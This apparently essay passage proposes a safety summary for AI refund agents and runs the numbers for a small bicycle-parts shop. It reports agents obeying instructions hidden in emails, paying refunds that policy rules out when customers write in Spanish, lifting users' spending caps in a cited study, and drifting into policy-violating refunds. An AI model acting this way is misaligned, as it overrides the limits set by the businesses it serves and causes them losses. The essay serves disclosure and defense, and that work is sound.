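| Behaviour | Filter | First attempt | Within ten attempts | 95% interval for ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays a refund the shop's policy rules out, in English | On | 3 of 300 | 12 of 300 (4%) | 2.3% to 6.9% |
| Pays a refund the shop's policy rules out, in Spanish | On | 12 of 300 | 36 of 300 (12%) | 8.8% to 16.2% |
| Reveals another customer's address | On | 0 of 300 | 3 of 300 (1%) | 0.3% to 2.9% |
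| Obeys an instruction hidden in an email | On | 6 of 300 | 45 of 300 (15%) | 11.4% to 19.5% |
| Obeys an instruction hidden in an email | Off | 30 of 300 | 90 of 300 (30%) | 25.1% to 35.4% |

A note under the results gives the remaining test conditions. Another AI model played the customers, and a refund counted only if the order system recorded a payment. The developer wrote the tests after training the model. An outside tester repeated the English refund test and found 14 failures in 300, close to the developer's 12.

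### A twelve-person company decides

Suppose a company with twelve employees sells bicycle parts online and wants an agent to handle refunds. It no longer has to build one, because Amazon's cloud business has added such agents to its customer-service product (PYMNTS, *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds*, 2026). The table shows how the summary might change the company's plans.

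| Line in the summary | What the shop would have done | What it does instead |
|---|---|---|
| Tested and not tested | Pick a cheaper model, whose own summary lists payments as "not tested" | Pick Larch |
| Results for improper refunds | Guess a refund limit | Set it at $100 |
| Results for hidden instructions | Let the agent pay refunds that customers request by email | Have an employee approve those |
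| Known failures | Let the agent accept a customer's account of an exception | Pay only if an employee has recorded the exception |
| Safeguards | Use a marketplace's default settings | Switch the filter on |
| What the deployer must do | Write the refund limit into the agent's instructions | Enforce it in the payment system |
| Changes | Accept each new version automatically | Check the refund results first |
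| Contact and notice | Discover a new trick from the monthly accounts | Pause payments when the warning arrives |

The cheaper model might resist fraud better than Larch, but the shop can't calculate a refund limit without a failure rate.

To find the limit, the shop compares the cost of having an employee check a request with the loss it would expect if the agent decided alone. It gets 3,500 refund requests a year, and one in seven isn't owed. An employee spends five minutes on each, which costs about $2. Letting the agent decide is cheaper as long as:

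share of requests not owed × failure rate × refund < cost of a check

If the developer had tested only in English, the shop would use the 4% rate. The expected loss would be 1/7 × 4%, or about 0.57%, of each refund, so the break-even refund, where the expected loss reaches $2, would be $350. But a fifth of the shop's requests are in Spanish, which raises the average failure rate to 5.6% and lowers the break-even refund to $250. Dishonest customers can also read the summary and may all start writing in Spanish, which would raise the failure rate to 12% and lower the break-even refund to $117.

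The shop therefore sets a limit of $100 for everyone. A lower limit for Spanish speakers alone would be unfair to honest customers and possibly illegal. The calculation assumes that every dishonest customer tries ten times, which is pessimistic, and that employees catch every improper claim, which is optimistic.

Letting the agent pay is still worthwhile. About 2,800 of the requests are for less than $100, averaging $40, and leaving them to the agent saves $5,600 of staff time. Even if all 400 improper requests among them came in Spanish and 12% succeeded, the shop would lose only $1,920.

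The limit protects the shop only if the agent can't change it. According to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026), researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten frontier models, and nine lifted spending caps by bypassing policies that users had set. An instruction such as "never refund more than $100" is therefore weaker protection than a payment system that rejects larger refunds.

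The shop also needs to keep checking after launch. *How to tackle agentic drift and build trust at scale* (Amla, 2026) mentions a customer-service agent that began approving refunds against company policy. Amla works for Kyndryl, which sells consulting on such problems, so the anecdote is weak evidence of how common they are. But checking twenty payments a month would cost the shop only about $40.

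The line on changes matters more to a shop that already uses Larch 3.0. With that version's 5% failure rate in Spanish, the same calculation gave a refund limit of $280. After the upgrade, the limit should be less than half that, and a shop that missed the change would take on more risk than it had chosen.

### Existing templates

Developers can start from several existing templates. The EU's *Model Documentation Form* accompanies the code of practice for general-purpose models. Chae and colleagues designed a "safety card" for models that anyone can download, while Sidhpurwala and colleagues designed a "hazard-aware" card for whole systems. NIST's July 2026 draft has a basic template and a more detailed default version.

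| Part of the summary | EU form | Chae and colleagues' safety card | Sidhpurwala and colleagues' system card | NIST's default version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested and not tested | Intended or restricted uses only | Yes, with boxes for untested languages and agents | Intended use and scope, but no list of untested uses | Intended use recommended; unsuitable uses optional |
| Results with conditions | None | Number of cases, judge and date; benchmarks optional | Test results and a probability for each hazard, but no fixed form | Results recommended; intervals optional |
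| Known failures | None | Yes, with a request to "be specific" | Log of hazards | Recommended in some cases |
| Safeguards by route | Routes, but not their safeguards | A yes/no box for filtering | Safeguards for each hazard, but not by route | Outside its scope |
| What the deployer must do | Technical means of integration | Space for advice; retest after further training | No fixed field | No fixed field |
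| Changes | Document's version and date | Card's version and date | Full change log | Optional change log |
| Contact and notice | Contact under the code, but no warnings | Contact, but no deadline | Contact and fixed hazards, but no deadline | Contact and past incidents recommended; no deadline for warnings |

The EU form has the largest gap. It has no line for safety test results or known failures, although developers use it to report the energy used in training to the authorities, to two significant figures. Firms that build on the model get facts such as its maximum input size, licence type and any required hardware, which help them install an agent but not set its refund limit.

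The code's *Transparency Chapter* partly makes up for this. Developers that sign the code must publish a contact for firms building on their models and give those firms, normally within 14 days of a request, the further information they need to understand the model's abilities and limits. A shop in Madrid that built its own agent could ask how often the model pays improper refunds, though the developer could refuse to reveal trade secrets. But the shop has to know what to ask, and only that shop gets the answer. If developers published their answers to common questions, which would take little extra work, one well-informed customer's question could help thousands of others.

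Chae and colleagues offer the best template for disclosing known failures and gaps in testing. Their card is less suitable for reporting results, because it prioritizes a model's origins, including which other models supplied its training data, and makes benchmark scores optional. A firm that plans to retrain a downloaded model needs that history, but the bicycle shop can do little with it. The card also relies heavily on tick boxes such as "resists role-play jailbreaks". A developer could tick that box whether it had made ten attempts or ten thousand, and whether the model had resisted 60% of them or 99%.

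The best example of disclosing changes is one that Sidhpurwala and colleagues invented for a health chatbot. Users trick the chatbot into giving dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The developer gives the weakness an identifier, adjusts a filter and adds an instruction to send such users to a doctor. The next card logs all of this beside the new version number and records that an earlier update affected no safety components, so a deployer could see at a glance which update to examine. However, the log doesn't give the failure rate before or after the fix, and it refers to an incident report that only the developer's staff can open.

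NIST's draft is the most flexible. Its basic template requires only enough information to identify the model, and anyone may write a "profile" that adds fields or makes optional ones mandatory. For agents that pay refunds, a retail trade association could write a profile that requires confidence intervals, results by language and a change log. Developers wouldn't have to adopt it, since the standard is voluntary, but large customers could ask them to.

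Filters would be harder to include because the draft defines a model as its architecture and parameters, which excludes filters that check the model's output. Amironesei and Dunietz say they found no principled way to include some surrounding parts without documenting whole systems, for which practices are less mature. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the center had asked NIST, at the outline stage, for clearer guidance on documenting systems. The bicycle shop's case supports the center's request, because the filter halves the success rate of hidden instructions. The summary only needs to state which filters come with each way of buying access and what difference they make, without describing the whole system.

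### Warnings about new problems

The proposed 24-hour warning has a precedent in securities law. Since 2023, US public companies have had to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. They use Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events between regular reports. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the AI Disclosures Project, proposes a similar requirement for AI.

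Under the proposal, a company would report when an AI failure had a meaningful effect on its operations, customers, legal compliance or finances. Examples include a model that misprices loans and a sudden loss of access to another company's model. A change to a model would not by itself require a report. The company would also explain how it uses, tests and oversees AI in a new section of its annual report. Machine-readable labels would help analysts compare companies.

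Developers should keep warnings to deployers separate from product announcements, because a general channel for AI news will probably fill with good news, as companies' 8-K filings have. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025. An AI model classified about two thirds of those with usable text as positive in tone. Companies mostly announced deals and financial results, and few filings mentioned safety.

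The brief also argues that the cybersecurity rule has made reports faster and easier to compare, but it gives no figures from before and after the rule. The proposal covers only what investors would care about, so it would miss most of what the bicycle shop needs to know. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies when the brief appeared, so the new item would not have applied to them. Strauss and colleagues want to reverse changes from 2012 that made it easier for large companies to stay private.

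Four business days is also too slow for a shop. Suppose a new trick that works on 60% of attempts spreads online, and the shop faces ten attempts a day for $40 each. It would lose $240 a day. Four business days after a Thursday is the following Wednesday, six days later, when the shop would have lost $1,440.

A false alarm costs much less. If the shop pauses payments, employees handle about eight extra requests a day, which costs roughly $15. Pausing is therefore worthwhile if the warning has more than about a 6% chance of being right. But shops would learn to ignore warnings if false alarms were frequent, so it makes sense for the developer to reproduce the fault before issuing a warning.

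The warning should say which versions and ways of buying access are affected, what the agent might do, what to switch off, and when to expect more news. It doesn't have to explain how to exploit the weakness. A warning such as "Stop Larch 3.1 from paying refunds requested by email" protects the shop and gives a thief little help. In the health chatbot example, by contrast, the card mentions the weakness only after the developer has fixed it.

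### Objections

Small developers may not be able to afford the tests. The results for Larch needed at most 15,000 attempts, or about $750 at five cents each, plus staff time. If the total is $5,000 per version, that is $5 per customer for a developer with 1,000 customers but $250 for one with twenty. A small developer should therefore be free to write "not tested" on any line. It may lose some sales, but buyers will know which tests are missing, and a marketplace that wanted to sell the model could pay for them.

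Keeping the summary up to date also costs money. Amironesei and Dunietz warn that the more thorough a document is, the harder it is to keep current, which is another reason to limit the number of results. Sidhpurwala and colleagues would generate most of the card automatically from the records developers create when they build and test a model, and have published a working example. This would work well for version numbers, filter settings and test results. A person would still have to decide which known failures matter to a deployer and write them up.

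Developers could also choose easy tests or train their models to do well on the published ones. Chae and colleagues discuss the related problem of "safetywashing", in which an organisation publishes safety information without becoming much safer. They expect selective disclosure to be harder if a model's card, usage policy and licence have to agree. That seems a weak check, because the developer writes all three. Their other suggestions, outside audits and checks by the websites that host models, are more promising. The summary can help by showing whether the developer wrote each test before or after training and whether anyone else has repeated it.

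Publishing weaknesses helps attackers somewhat. Sidhpurwala and colleagues reply that critics once said the same of open-source software, where public scrutiny helped people find and fix flaws faster. Like ISED, they would keep the exact method of attack from the public. Models differ from software in that a developer can often fix a software flaw in days, while a model's weakness may last until the next version. But the harm can be small. If every dishonest customer read Larch's summary and switched to Spanish, the bicycle shop would lose about $1,000 a year more than it does with its current mix of languages. Most of them won't read it, and a determined thief could find the weakness by trying both languages.

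A short summary can omit something important, particularly if the developer decides what to leave out. A rule would reduce this risk by requiring the summary to include any known failure that occurred in more than 1% of test cases and could cost customers money or expose personal data. Each line would also point to the relevant page of the full card. Neither measure would help a shop whose main risk is unusual, such as an agent that recommends the wrong brake for a bicycle. The most important line for that shop may be one stating that the risk was not tested.

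Finally, the summary could become boilerplate, as cybersecurity warnings did. Even test results stop being useful if every model scores close to zero. The body that keeps the shared list could review the entries each year. If more than 90% of developers gave the same answer to a question, the body would move the common wording to the list and replace the question with a more revealing one.

### A trial of the summary

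Since most of the evidence comes from investors, somebody should test the summary on deployers before lawmakers require it. A standards agency or university could recruit people who choose software at companies with fewer than fifty employees and divide them at random into three groups:

- One group gets an ordinary full system card.
- Another gets the same card with the summary's facts added to the relevant sections.
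- The last gets that expanded card with the summary in front.

A trial with only the old and new documents could show that the new one worked, but not whether the added facts, the layout, or both helped. The middle group gets the added facts without the new layout. If it does better than the group with the ordinary card, the added facts help. If the group with the summary does better still, the layout helps too.

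Each person would have 45 minutes to set up a refund agent for a shop like the bicycle-parts shop. They would choose a model and a way of buying access, set a refund limit, and decide whether the agent may pay refunds requested by email. They could use an AI assistant, as they might at work. The researchers would know each model's failure rates and use them to calculate how much each person's choices would cost the shop in a year. With the bicycle shop's figures, having employees check every request costs $7,000. A $100 limit costs about $3,300, made up of $1,400 for checking larger requests and $1,920 for improper refunds.

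This score is more useful than Rao and colleagues' count of people who switched models, because switching isn't always an improvement.

The number of people needed depends on how much the scores vary. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly:

n = 16 × (σ / δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. If costs have a standard deviation of $3,000 and the smallest saving worth detecting is $800, each group needs 225 people, or 675 in all.

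The researchers should vary whether the better model has the longer document, so that nobody can succeed by always choosing the model with the longer one. In a third of the cases, they should put the deciding fact only in the full card. If people with the summary stop reading too early, they will do worse in those cases, and the researchers can measure how much harm the summary does.

If the summary helped, a cloud marketplace could test it by showing it to a random half of new buyers. Improper refunds may be too rare in any one shop to give a clear result within six months, so the marketplace could instead record whether buyers switched on the filter, what limits they set and how quickly they paused payments after a warning.

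The trial could also count against the proposal. If the group with the summary did no better than the group with the expanded card, developers should add the new facts to their cards and drop the two-page summary. If the summary group did much worse when the summary left out the deciding fact, the summary would need a stricter rule on omissions before it became compulsory.
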